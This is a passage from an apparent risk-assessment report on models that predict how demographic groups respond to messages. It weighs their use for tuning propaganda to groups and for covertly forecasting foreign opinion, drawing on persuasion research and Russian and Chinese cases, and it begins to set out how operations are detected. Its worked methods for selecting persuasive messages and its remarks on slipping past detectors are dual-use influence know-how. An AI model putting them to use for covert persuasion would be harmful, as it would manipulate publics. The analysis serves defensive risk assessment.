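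## Judging the risk of messages tuned to each group

Suppose an operator wants to turn people against a plan to subsidise heat pumps. One message says that the pumps leave old houses cold, and another says that most of the subsidy will go to landlords. Message tuning here means sending the first to older homeowners and the second to young renters, because a model predicts that each group will respond best to the message it is sent.

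Tuning messages to each group does more harm than sending everybody the same message only if four things are true. The groups have to respond differently to the same message, and the model has to predict how. Each message then has to reach the group the operator chose it for, and the change of mind has to last until it matters, such as until a vote. A new group-response model could improve only the prediction, so its value to an operator depends on how well the other three conditions hold without it.

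### What tuning gains in an invented case

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, half are homeowners and half are renters. The cold-house message changes the minds of 3% of the homeowners and 1% of the renters, while the landlord message changes the minds of 1% of the homeowners and 3% of the renters. Sending everyone the same message persuades 2,000 people, with 1,500 in one group and 500 in the other. Sending each group the message that works better on it persuades 3,000.

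No operator can match messages to segments perfectly. If a predictor picks the better message for a segment 70% of the time, the tuned messages move an average of 0.7 × 3,000 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 2,400 people. Tuning then gains 400 people, or 0.4% of the audience. It would gain nothing if the predictor were right half the time.

The gain shrinks as the segments become more alike:

| How the segments respond | One message for all | Perfect matching | Predictor right 70% of the time |
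|---|---|---|---|
| Each has its own better message (3% against 1%) | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Each has its own better message, but only just (2.2% against 1.8%) | 2,000 | 2,200 | 2,080 |
| Both messages move 2% of both segments | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The same message is better in both (3% against 1%) | 3,000 with the better message | 3,000 | 2,400 |

In the last case, an operator who already knows which message is better would move 600 fewer people by following the predictor instead. An operator who doesn't know would still gain from the predictor, since choosing a message by coin toss moves 2,000 people on average. But that gain comes from finding a stronger message for everybody, which I'll call screening, and doesn't depend on any difference between the groups.

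The marginal risk is even smaller, because the operator has other ways to choose messages. In the first case, an operator using a chatbot that picks correctly 65% of the time would already move 2,300 people, and using the new model would move 100 more. The operator could also test the messages on real people. If opinion in both segments is roughly evenly split, a trial with 2,000 people per message in each segment would identify the better message about 90% of the time, allowing the operator to move 2,800 people.

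### How differently groups respond

*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct estimate of what targeting can achieve. The researchers tested advertisements on Americans, used machine learning to predict which would persuade whom, and then compared targeting with simpler strategies in survey experiments. When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70% more effective. But most of that advantage came from one of the two policies they studied, and the advantage was smaller when they used targeting to choose which policy to talk to each person about.

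Targeting by one trait worked as well as targeting by several. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works" in the sense that extra attributes add a benefit. A survey-trained model might predict better than a chatbot only for groups that are small or defined by combined traits. If a single common trait such as party captures most of the benefit, an operator has little use for better predictions about those groups.

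Tappin and colleagues measured the advertisements' effects on real people before targeting anyone, and the operator would also need to do this. Their result shows what an operator can gain by knowing how groups respond, but it doesn't show that a language model could supply that knowledge.

Other research suggests that groups usually differ less in how they respond. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) reports that political science research consistently finds small and uniform effects from advertisements. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) likewise describes research finding that a persuasive message sways people in broadly similar ways whatever their demographic traits. A message that works on Democrats tends to work on Republicans too, even if the two groups start with very different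 views.

Turnout may be an exception, because an advertisement that motivates one side can discourage the other. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect but had modestly different effects on some groups. An average of zero does not show that nobody responded, and an assessor should treat attempts to discourage a group from voting separately from attempts to persuade it. To discourage voting, the operator mostly needs to know who is likely to vote for the other side, which the operator can learn from past election results without any model.

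### An opinion and a change of opinion

A survey-trained model predicts what a group thinks, but tuning a message to that group requires predicting how much the message will change what the group thinks. Researchers call this change a treatment effect. They measure it by showing the message to randomly chosen people and comparing their average answer with that of people who didn't see it.

A model can predict a group's opinion accurately and still fail to predict how a message will change it. Suppose 40% of renters support the subsidy, and 37% do after reading the landlord message. A model that predicts 39% in both cases is off by only one and two points, which would be excellent for a survey prediction, but it predicts that the message has no effect. Another model might predict 55% and 52%. Its estimates of support are 15 points too high, but it correctly predicts the three-point drop. An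 operator can use accurate survey predictions to see where there may be room to persuade people, but can learn little from them about what would persuade those people.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how well models that predict people's answers can also predict the effects of messages on those answers. They used data from an experiment that gave 59,508 people in 62 countries one of 11 climate messages and exercises, or none. Three small commercial models predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policy and willingness to take an environmental action. On a 100-point scale, the models missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points, hardly more than regressions trained on real answers (23 to 24). But they missed the treatment effects by about 9 points, roughly twice the regressions' error.

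Across countries, the correlation between errors in predicting individual answers and errors in estimating effects was only 0.10. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of how similar people had answered, the models predicted individual answers more accurately, but their estimates of the effects got worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error for the effect on action rose from 8 points to 44.

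The models did worst on behaviour. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to push in the opposite direction, the predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should have, but those on action showed no consistent pattern. GPT-4o-mini also greatly overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs, with a correlation of 0.39 in its basic predictions and 0.11 in the human data. An operator who wanted people to stay at home on election day, or to join a protest, would get poorer guidance than one who only wanted to change their survey answers.

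These models were cheap and already old when the paper appeared, and stronger ones may do better. But the problem in a model like Suh and colleagues' comes from its training data. SubPOP records how groups answered questions and doesn't compare people who had read a message with people who hadn't. So accuracy at predicting answers, however high, gives the assessor almost no evidence of how useful such a model is for tuning messages.

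### Predicting which messages work

People are poor at predicting which messages will persuade, including those who do it for a living. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), David Broockman and colleagues asked campaign professionals to predict the effects of 172 messages that the researchers had tested in a large survey experiment. The professionals did barely better than chance.

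In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed all 146 experiments that US campaigns had run on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited use in identifying the effective ones, and what worked changed with the context. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that young, highly political campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on everyone else. So even a moderately accurate predictor could improve on an operator's judgement.

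Language models seem to be at least moderately accurate at predicting how people in general respond. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments containing 476 treatment effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans under each condition, then calculated the difference in average answers between conditions. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

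The study has since appeared in *Nature* with Ashokkumar as lead author. Predictions remained strongly correlated with the results of experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the finding. Open-weight models also did well. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of experts' predictions.

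GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to the economist Steve Bickley's account of the paper. That error is serious for a scientist planning an experiment, but it hardly matters to an operator who only wants to know which of ten messages is strongest. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this kind of misuse by having GPT-4 identify social media content likely to reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated against COVID. Bickley notes that a model may refuse to write such messages but still help someone rank existing ones.

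The 0.85 calls for some caution because it pools experiments on many subjects. Part of it may come from distinguishing strong interventions from weak ones, which is easier than choosing between two drafts of the same argument. *Simulating Public Opinion* gives a less favorable picture of predictions about the field. It describes a project in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of published field experiments with about 78% accuracy overall, but did worse on studies of gender and on those outside the West. A foreign operator would often want predictions about such places.

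#### Differences between groups

Tuning messages to each group requires a model to predict how groups depart from the average effect. Results for this are much weaker than for predicting the average effect itself, which is all that screening requires.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) compared human respondents with respondents simulated by GPT-4o in 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal trait. For each combination, the researchers tested whether the trait made the treatment work better, worse or no differently. The simulated respondents agreed with the humans in 91 combinations (84%), and in all 91 the trait made no difference. GPT-4o therefore did not correctly identify any real difference, and a program that always predicted no difference would have scored at least as well.

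Research on interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, supports the same conclusion. According to *The AI interviewer*, when researchers used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments, it reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Interactions are usually smaller than main effects, which makes them harder to detect with human participants too, so even a perfect simulator would show some of this gap.

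Models may also predict differences that don't exist. In a Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. If they also exaggerate differences in how groups react to messages, an operator who trusted them would write separate messages for groups that respond alike, and could do worse than with one good message, as in the last row of the table above.

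#### Models trained on experiments

Training a model on experiments instead of ordinary surveys can bring it closer to what an operator needs. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, using 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies held out of training, their best model's response distributions matched the real ones 26% better than its base model's did.

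Kolluri and colleagues released the data and models, so an assessor should count them as part of the baseline. A later developer who trains a similar model on similar data adds little to that baseline. But the 26% improvement was in predicting responses, and given Li and Ji's results, we can't assume that predictions of treatment effects improved as well. The assessor needs to see those predictions scored separately, ideally by group.

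### The dispute over personalised persuasion

An operator can give a chatbot facts about an audience and have it write messages to suit that audience, instead of having a model choose among finished messages. Three experiments with apparently conflicting results dominate the discussion of whether this works.

Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four political issues for Americans recruited online. Some participants read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own traits, some read one tailored to the wrong traits, and others read the best general message GPT-4 could write. The tailored messages moved opinion by an average of 4.83 points on a 100-point scale and the general ones by 6.20, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Judging by the reported P value, the true effect of tailoring, compared with a general message, was probably between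 a loss of about 3.6 points and a gain of about 0.9. Tailoring to more traits didn't noticeably help.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find the opposite. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes, and in half the conditions the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher when they faced GPT-4 with this information than when they faced a person without it. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 with the information was more persuasive than the person 64.4% of the time. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the information than without it.

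The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with a human, so it mixes the effect of personal information with other differences between the two. Isolating that effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that personalisation made a significant difference in this comparison too, but they withdrew the claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). The estimate is 48.7% higher odds with personalisation, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. With only 150 debates in each of the two conditions, the data are consistent with either a large benefit or none.

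The third experiment is much the largest. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. They personalised the conversations in several ways, from adding the participant's views to the prompt to training the models on personal data. On average, personalisation increased the change in opinion by 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point. Other changes did more:

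| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a single written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for less than a twentieth of the effect.

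#### What may reconcile the results

After Salvi and colleagues' correction, the three experiments no longer contradict each other. A small benefit, such as the one reported in *Science*, is well within the other two experiments' ranges of uncertainty.

Studies that do report a clear benefit often compare a matching message with a mismatched one. In Hackenburg and Margetts' study, tailored messages did 1.7 points better than messages tailored to the wrong traits but 1.4 points worse than general ones, and neither difference was significant. A researcher who had left out the general message could have presented the same data as encouraging for personalisation. The general message is the right comparison for judging risk because an operator can always send it instead.

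What researchers measure also matters. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* tested political advertisements matched to the reader's personality, and estimated that a better match would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. But this figure counts people whose rating of the advertisement's persuasiveness passed the midpoint of a five-point scale. Someone may find an advertisement convincing without changing their mind about the party behind it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews this research, points out that such ratings don't necessarily match changes in attitude or behaviour.

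Personality may be a better basis for tailoring than demographics. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT's messages influenced attitudes and intentions when they matched traits such as personality or moral values, in marketing and health as well as politics. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that a pop-up warning didn't remove the advantage of personality-matched advertisements. If these results hold for real changes in opinion, they are a reason to worry about systems that infer an individual's personality from posts, which a model trained on how Southerners or Catholics answer surveys doesn't do.

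Conversation also makes it harder to compare tailored messages with untailored ones, because a person who argues with a chatbot for nine minutes tells it what they think and why. The chatbot can respond to this whether or not it received a profile at the start. So personal data might add more to a single message or advertisement than to a conversation, although Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from using it in single messages.

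Hackenburg and Margetts also suggest that GPT-4 may have failed to tailor well because it had a stereotyped idea of what each group believes. If so, a more accurate model of the group might help, which is the best argument for expecting a release to increase the harm from message tuning. The *Science* experiment is strong evidence against it. Even when the models received each participant's own opinion, in many cases with the participant's own explanation of it, the benefit was under one point, and this is far better information than a prediction about that person's demographic group.

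#### Newer results

Research from 2026 shows that the *Science* paper's advice to argue with information doesn't apply to every model, but it hasn't superseded the paper's findings on personalisation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking for facts and evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less persuasive. An assessor therefore shouldn't expect rankings of techniques to carry over from one model to the next.

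Newer results on personalisation itself remain mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for charitable donations in two studies. Personalised appeals raised more than general ones only in the second study, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worst in both. The researchers think personalisation worked better in the second study because its message writers were more like the recipients.

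In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 Americans texts on ten divisive issues. Texts that GPT-4 had tailored to each reader's profile changed attitudes no more than neutral text did. Every model had the profiles, so this doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, but it does show that personal data can't be relied on to make a weak message work. Training a small model on arguments that Anthropic had collected for persuasion research made its texts about 0.3 standard deviations more persuasive.

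None of these personalisation trials used a model as capable as the best models of late 2026. A current model could probably make better use of a profile, but it could also write a better general message. The benefit of tailoring is how much better the tailored message works than the general one.

### Reaching the right people for long enough

Predicting a group's response to a message helps an operator only if the message reaches that group. Advertisers can pay a platform to show a message only to people over 65 in one region. An operator with fake accounts has less control, because anyone may read a public post and the platform's algorithm determines who sees it. Even the Malaysian platform, which had voter records for every constituency, mostly used its accounts to inflate engagement.

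In the invented case, suppose the operator places 80% of people in the correct segment and sends the rest the message chosen for the other segment. With a predictor that is right 70% of the time, the chance that a person receives the better message falls to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. The operator then moves 2,240 people, and the gain from tuning drops from 400 people to 240.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted some of their participants again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, and found that 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained. If the extra effect of tuning fades at the same rate, between 86 and 101 of those 240 people would still hold their new opinion after a month, or about a tenth of the 1,000 extra people whom perfect tuning could have moved. The effects of short messages may fade faster than those of conversations, so even this estimate could be too high.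 An operator could avoid most of this loss by sending the message the day before a vote or by repeating it.

All these figures also depend on people being as attentive as paid participants. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues call the difficulty of holding people's attention perhaps the most important limit on persuasion outside the laboratory.

Small effects can add up in a large audience. A gain of 100 people in 100,000 would be 10,000 in an audience of ten million, enough to decide a very close election if all of them were voters who switched sides. But few covert operators have an audience that large, and those who do could gain more by improving the message that everybody sees. A declared campaign with a large advertising budget is better placed to benefit from tuning than most influence operations.

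### Evidence to require before a release

To judge this risk, an assessor needs randomised experiments that the developer kept out of training, because survey questions can't settle it. In these experiments, real people from several groups saw different messages on the same issue. The model picks a message for each group, and the assessor looks up how far that message moved the group. The assessor then repeats this with a single message that the model picks for everyone, and again with the messages that a strong general chatbot picks.

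If the group-by-group choices beat the model's single choice, the model is useful for tuning messages to each group. If they don't, but the single choice beats the chatbot's, the model is useful for screening messages, which an operator could also exploit. The chatbot is a demanding baseline because GPT-4 predicted average effects well without special training.

A single experiment is unlikely to be large enough to detect the difference between a message that moves 3% of a segment and one that moves 1%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting it, a simple yes-or-no survey needs about 10,000 people for each message in each segment. Asking people's opinion both before and after the message reduces that number considerably, and the assessor can also pool results from many experiments. The assessor should treat a result based on a few hundred people per group as inconclusive.

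The assessor should look just as closely at what the developer trained the model on. The *Science* experiment included a predictor of persuasion, trained on 56,283 conversations in which researchers recorded how people's opinions changed. At each turn, it scored at least 12 possible replies and sent the best one. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of that year's leading systems.

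An operator could use a group-response model to tune messages to each group by scoring drafts from a text generator and keeping the one with the highest predicted agreement. The assessor can test this on a harmless subject, such as recycling, by comparing how volunteers respond to drafts selected by the model and to others selected at random or by a chatbot. There is little reason to expect a model trained only on survey answers to do better than the chatbot. A model trained on records of people changing their minds deserves much stricter scrutiny, even if it predicts survey answers poorly.

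## Judging the risk of covert opinion forecasting

A government that plans to cut off a neighbour's gas, or to send patrol boats into disputed waters, would like to know beforehand how the neighbour's public will react. It may also want to know which issues already divide people, because a divided public is slower to respond, and which groups would tolerate a limited provocation and which would demand retaliation. Reactions to events people have never experienced, such as an invasion, are the hardest to predict.

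Ordinary surveys measure existing divisions well. A pollster can also describe a provocation and ask people what they would do, but their answers may not match their later behaviour. A group-response model can at best predict what people would tell a pollster.

### Four ways to learn what a public thinks

| Source | Cost | Speed | Secrecy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published polls | Little or nothing | Immediate, if somebody has asked the question | High, because anyone may read them | Good for the question and date of the poll |
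| Poll commissioned through a front | High for each question | Days to weeks | The client is hidden, but respondents see the questions | Best for current opinion, weaker for hypothetical events |
| Social media monitoring | Continuing cost of software and staff | Nearly live | High, though platforms may notice the scraping | Good for what active users say, poor for everyone else |
| Group-response model | Almost nothing per query | Seconds | High on the user's own computer | Varies by group, and unknown for events that have not happened |

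Russia's preparations for invading Ukraine show how a poll can be run through a front. In late January 2022, a firm called Research and Branding asked Ukrainians whether a "great war" was possible, whether their army could fend off an invasion and whether they were ready to defend the country. Miller and Belton, in *Russia's Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed*, describe the firm as having close ties to the FSB, Russia's security service. Ukrainian officials told them that the client was Vladimir Sivkovich, a former deputy head of Ukraine's security council whom Ukraine accuses of running sleeper agents. Ukrainian intelligence eventually obtained the results.

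The poll's questions may not have alarmed anyone. *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that 90% of Ukrainians knew about the Russian build-up by early February, so a poll about war would have seemed natural. The same questions would have looked much stranger two years earlier. A model's secrecy is therefore most useful before a crisis becomes visible, when a government is still choosing what to do.

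### What a model could add

The clearest advantage is that a user can ask the model a question no pollster has asked, without anyone in the target country knowing. The user can also vary the question. For example, five pretexts, four levels of force and three dates make 60 versions of a provocation, far more than a pollster could test on the same respondents. But existing open-weight models already allow this, so a new release would help such a user only if it gave better answers.

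Testing many versions can also make an unpopular one look acceptable. Suppose that 60% of a public would oppose every one of the 60 versions, and that the model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The model will predict only about 41% opposition to the version that looks safest. The user would then pick that version, believing most people would accept it. A poll of a few hundred real people would expose the mistake, so a more realistic use of the model may be to narrow 60 ideas down to three, then pay for a small poll on those. This would save money and reveal less than polling on all of them.

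Government restrictions on polling spoil a model's training data in the very places where a model might seem especially useful. Truex (2025) finds in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* that researchers struggle to get representative samples and honest answers there, and that the very high support people express for the regime is probably exaggerated. A model trained on those answers would learn the exaggeration. Kohanets reports in *Kremlin Uses Secret Polling Network to Track War Support and Putin Approval* that 93% of the people approached for one 2023 survey in Russia declined to take part. A developer could use data from neighbouring countries or emigrants instead, but would then need local interviews to find out whether the substitution worked.

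### Why a forecast is hard to trust

Luo and colleagues point out that developers cannot validate a forecast in the usual way if the event never happens, because there is no outcome to compare it with. If a model predicts that a blockade would anger pensioners and the government then drops the idea, nobody learns whether the model was right. A user could ask real people about the blockade, but that would give up the secrecy and only measure how they say they would react.

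Good results on past events are weaker evidence of forecasting ability than they look. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 3,880 Czech survey respondents, including age, education, district and income, and asked how each had voted in 2021. The combined predictions came close to the official result. But the models' training data ran to October 2023 or later, so they could have learned the result from news reports. Neruda and colleagues describe the work as reconstruction and do not claim it as prediction.

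The same problem affects the published study closest to foreign opinion forecasting. *The Roots of International Perceptions* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, simulated how Americans' attitudes to China changed from 2005 to 2025. It used about 2,000 simulated Americans built from survey and Twitter profiles. In each simulated year, these agents chose articles about China by headline, read them, decided whether to revise their beliefs and then rated China from "very unfavorable" to "very favorable". The results followed the overall trend in Pew's polls.

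This is an impressive reconstruction, but the researchers already knew the real trend they were trying to reproduce, and the agent profiles for the simulated 2005 came from a 2024 survey. The agents also had to hold an opinion, whereas Pew lets people say they don't know. Sukiennik and colleagues then made the news coverage more neutral, and the agents' attitudes became less negative. A propagandist would want this second kind of forecast, but no poll exists to check it. The researchers present their work as a way to reduce bias between countries, and nothing in it suggests a covert purpose.

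Opinion is also harder to forecast after a shock, because most surveys are taken in fairly normal times and give a model little data on how an event such as a bombardment changes people. Professional forecasters face this problem too. In June 2026, Ukraine's president published leaked Russian projections of Vladimir Putin's approval rating. A political consultant told the Russian outlet Verstka, whose investigation Kohanets summarises, that the projections assumed no major shock, such as mobilisation or an end to the war. Covert forecasters often cannot make that assumption, because they are planning the shock themselves.

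### What states say they want and what they do

Chinese military researchers have written openly about simulating audiences. The best-known is Li Bicheng, who spent most of his career at People's Liberation Army (PLA) institutions and now teaches at a civilian university, still with PLA funding. In 2019 he and a colleague complained that Chinese propaganda posts ignored differences in personality, occupation and age, which made them easy to spot and delete. In 2020 he published a design for a system to simulate the guidance of online opinion. In testimony to a US congressional commission, *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) uses Li's example to show that the PLA could probably adopt such technology.

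*Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying*, a longer study, also from RAND, by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, examines the plan in detail. According to NTD's *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns*, it describes a simulated environment, or "supernetwork", for testing whether AI-written content moves opinion in the intended direction. The supernetwork is close in purpose to a group-response model, although it tests posts rather than a public's reaction to a blockade. The RAND researchers thought that the language models of the time were good enough for Li's proposal.

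Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no direct evidence, as of February 2024, that the PLA was using generative AI in influence operations. That could reflect secrecy, slow adoption or a decision not to use it. Political control may also hinder adoption. Chinese operators have to keep to approved talking points, but a model may produce unwelcome output, and even an accurate forecast of foreign opinion would often be unwelcome.

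Since then, Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* has concluded, partly from a defence contractor's claims, that the PLA has probably bought generative AI to analyse open sources. This makes adoption more plausible, but summarising foreign documents is a different task from predicting how a foreign public will react. Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) writes that Beijing wants predictive modelling to help offset its army's lack of combat experience, which is again an ambition.

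Monitoring public opinion is routine. ChinaFile's *Message Control* analysed about 3,100 procurement notices and related documents from 2007 to 2020, in which Chinese authorities sought software and services to track or manipulate online speech. GoLaxy's leaked papers describe similar monitoring of Taiwanese opinion during elections (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI banned users, apparently connected with Chinese policing, who had asked ChatGPT for "public opinion risk assessments" about protests, school bullying and traffic enforcement. They were asking a general chatbot to judge how the public might react to events, which is the nearest documented case to opinion forecasting with a language model. Most of the incidents seem to have been domestic.

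Russia's documented methods rely on real respondents. Verstka reported that the Federal Protective Service, which guards Russia's leaders, has its own sociologists, who can use census and phone registration records to correct for people who refuse to answer. State pollsters also prepare stress scenarios for officials, including the leaked projections. Kohanets writes for a Ukrainian outlet with links to the state, and many of Verstka's sources were anonymous, so the details deserve some caution.

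The United States has worked on the same problem from the defender's side. In 2021 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, chose teams for INCAS, a programme to help analysts detect and track foreign influence campaigns. Part of it aimed to "explain and anticipate population response to influence messaging" (DARPA, 2021). The teams were to divide a population by worldviews, morals and values, which DARPA expected to predict responses to political messages better than demographics do. In its planning slides, DARPA (2020) asks which segments of a population respond strongly and what characterises them, using the example of a campaign against American bases in an imaginary "Country X".

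An analyst needs that information to judge who is at risk from a campaign, and an attacker could use it to choose targets. However, the programme, which is now complete, had a published defensive purpose and was designed to study responses to messages already in circulation. DARPA's *INCAS* page also criticises fixed demographic segments built from survey and online data as too coarse and slow for this work. Most current group-response models use segments of that kind, so an intelligence service might find them inadequate.

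### Whether open polling already tells adversaries enough

One argument for releasing a group-response model is that adversaries can already read the polls. This is largely right for much-studied countries and recurring questions. Sukiennik and colleagues, for example, took their American profiles from public datasets and tried to reproduce answers that Pew and Gallup had already published. Withholding a model would not have hidden this data.

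The FSB's behaviour is evidence against the objection. It had data on Ukrainian social trends going back to 2006, yet it still received new polls with questions about invasion, so published polls evidently lacked some of the information it wanted. Pollsters ask about what interests their clients and readers, and few would ask whether people in one province would cooperate with an occupier.

Current models are least reliable on questions that pollsters have not asked, about groups that they rarely reach. Releasing a model adds useful knowledge only where it beats a general chatbot on questions with no close published equivalent. An assessor can look for such cases by removing whole subjects, such as territorial disputes or military service, from the model's training data and then comparing the model with the chatbot on those subjects.

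Releasing an inaccurate model can still be dangerous, because an adversary who cannot check its forecasts may act on a wrong one. For example, a government that wrongly expects a public to tolerate a blockade may be more likely to impose it.

### A contested border region

Suppose a developer has trained a model on national surveys from a country whose neighbour claims one of its eastern provinces. A user can enter a resident's region, age, first language and religion, and ask what share of such people would accept annexation. The country's own government might use the answers to find out where it has lost people's trust, and mediators might use them to draft an autonomy proposal, but the neighbour could use them to plan an occupation.

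Ukraine in 2022 is the closest precedent, and the Russian planners had real polls. Through the Ukrainian authorities, RUSI's researchers saw surveys that the FSB had commissioned that February. Only 27% of respondents trusted the presidency, while 68% supported the army. If Russia invaded, 40% said they would not defend Ukraine, and they lived disproportionately in the south and east. About half of this group said they would "adapt and survive".

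In an April 2021 poll by Research and Branding, 84% of Ukrainians said they would regard a further Russian advance as an occupation and 2% as a liberation. Refusing to fight, complying with an occupier and welcoming one are different responses, and a model with data only on trust in government cannot reliably distinguish them.

*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting* (Zabrodskyi et al.), whose authors include a Ukrainian general, reports that the FSB used surveys in planning the invasion. The surveys showed an apathetic public that distrusted its leaders, and the plan assumed that Russia could control this apathetic majority through heating, electricity and money. The FSB also prepared occupation administrations for Kyiv and the regions east of the Dnieper, but not for the other regions to the west. That fits the regional divide in the surveys, although other considerations could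 explain it.

The planners still misjudged the resistance. In the January poll, 48% said they were ready to defend the country. Ukrainian officials read this as millions of people willing to take up arms, while the FSB may have read it as a minority. According to Miller and Belton's sources, the FSB kept telling the Kremlin that Ukrainians would welcome Russian troops. Those sources had reason to embarrass the FSB, but Western officials confirmed key details. RUSI adds that the survey may have measured opinion accurately but given Russia little information about how the invasion would change it. A group-response model would have had the same limitation, and an official who wanted a more favorable answer could have reworded the question.

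It would also have much less data about the province than the FSB had about Ukraine. If 5% of the country's people live in the province and a fifth of those residents belong to a linguistic minority, a national survey of 2,000 people will include only about 20 of them, too few for a reliable estimate.

An accurate estimate could also be dangerous. Suppose the province's minority has 200,000 adults, and 50,000 of them would accept annexation. An occupier who treated the whole group as friendly would be wrong about three people in four. So would the country's own government if it treated the group as disloyal, and that government already has power over them. In Ukraine, Russian counterintelligence drew up lists that sorted people into four categories, from those to kill to those prepared to collaborate. A group-response model cannot identify individuals, but its estimates could become a reason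 to suspect an entire community.

A state preparing to seize territory can probably afford polls and informants, so a model based on national surveys would add little to its plans. Zabrodskyi and colleagues also note that Russia took control of southern Ukraine quickly without popular support, which suggests an occupier may not need to forecast whether residents would consent. The marginal risk is higher for a model trained on thousands of recent interviews from the province, especially if they covered sovereignty, secession or willingness to resist. Few others would have such data, and the residents who gave those answers could be among the people the model endangers.

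Before judging a group-response model, the assessor should test whether it can predict how opinion changed after a past shock, such as an invasion or annexation. The developer trains a version only on surveys from before the event, using a language model whose own training text also ends before then, and compares its predictions with polls taken afterwards. If the model misses the change, the assessor should not credit it with the ability to forecast the next one, but should still count the harm that a confident wrong answer could do to the people it describes.

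## Judging whether the misuse would be detected

An influence operation that uses a group-response model does less harm if somebody exposes it early. Defenders already miss many operations, so an assessor should count towards the model's marginal risk only how much harder it would make an operation to find.

Defenders rely mainly on five kinds of evidence:

| Method | What it looks for | Likely effect of a group-response model |
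|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for AI-written text | Word patterns typical of language models | None, because a separate generator writes the text |
| Coordination analysis | Accounts that share wording, links or timing more than chance would explain | Slightly weaker for wording, none for links or timing |
| Account and infrastructure evidence | Shared servers, addresses or sign-up dates | None |
| Checks on a group's opinions | A mix of views that a real group is unlikely to hold | Weaker for single questions, with a possible new signal across questions |
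| Monitoring by an AI provider | Prompts and files from someone building an operation | None on a hosted service, but nothing to see if the operator runs models privately |

### Classifiers for AI-written text

A classifier scores a passage and labels it AI-written if the score passes a threshold. With a higher threshold, it mislabels less human writing but misses more AI text.

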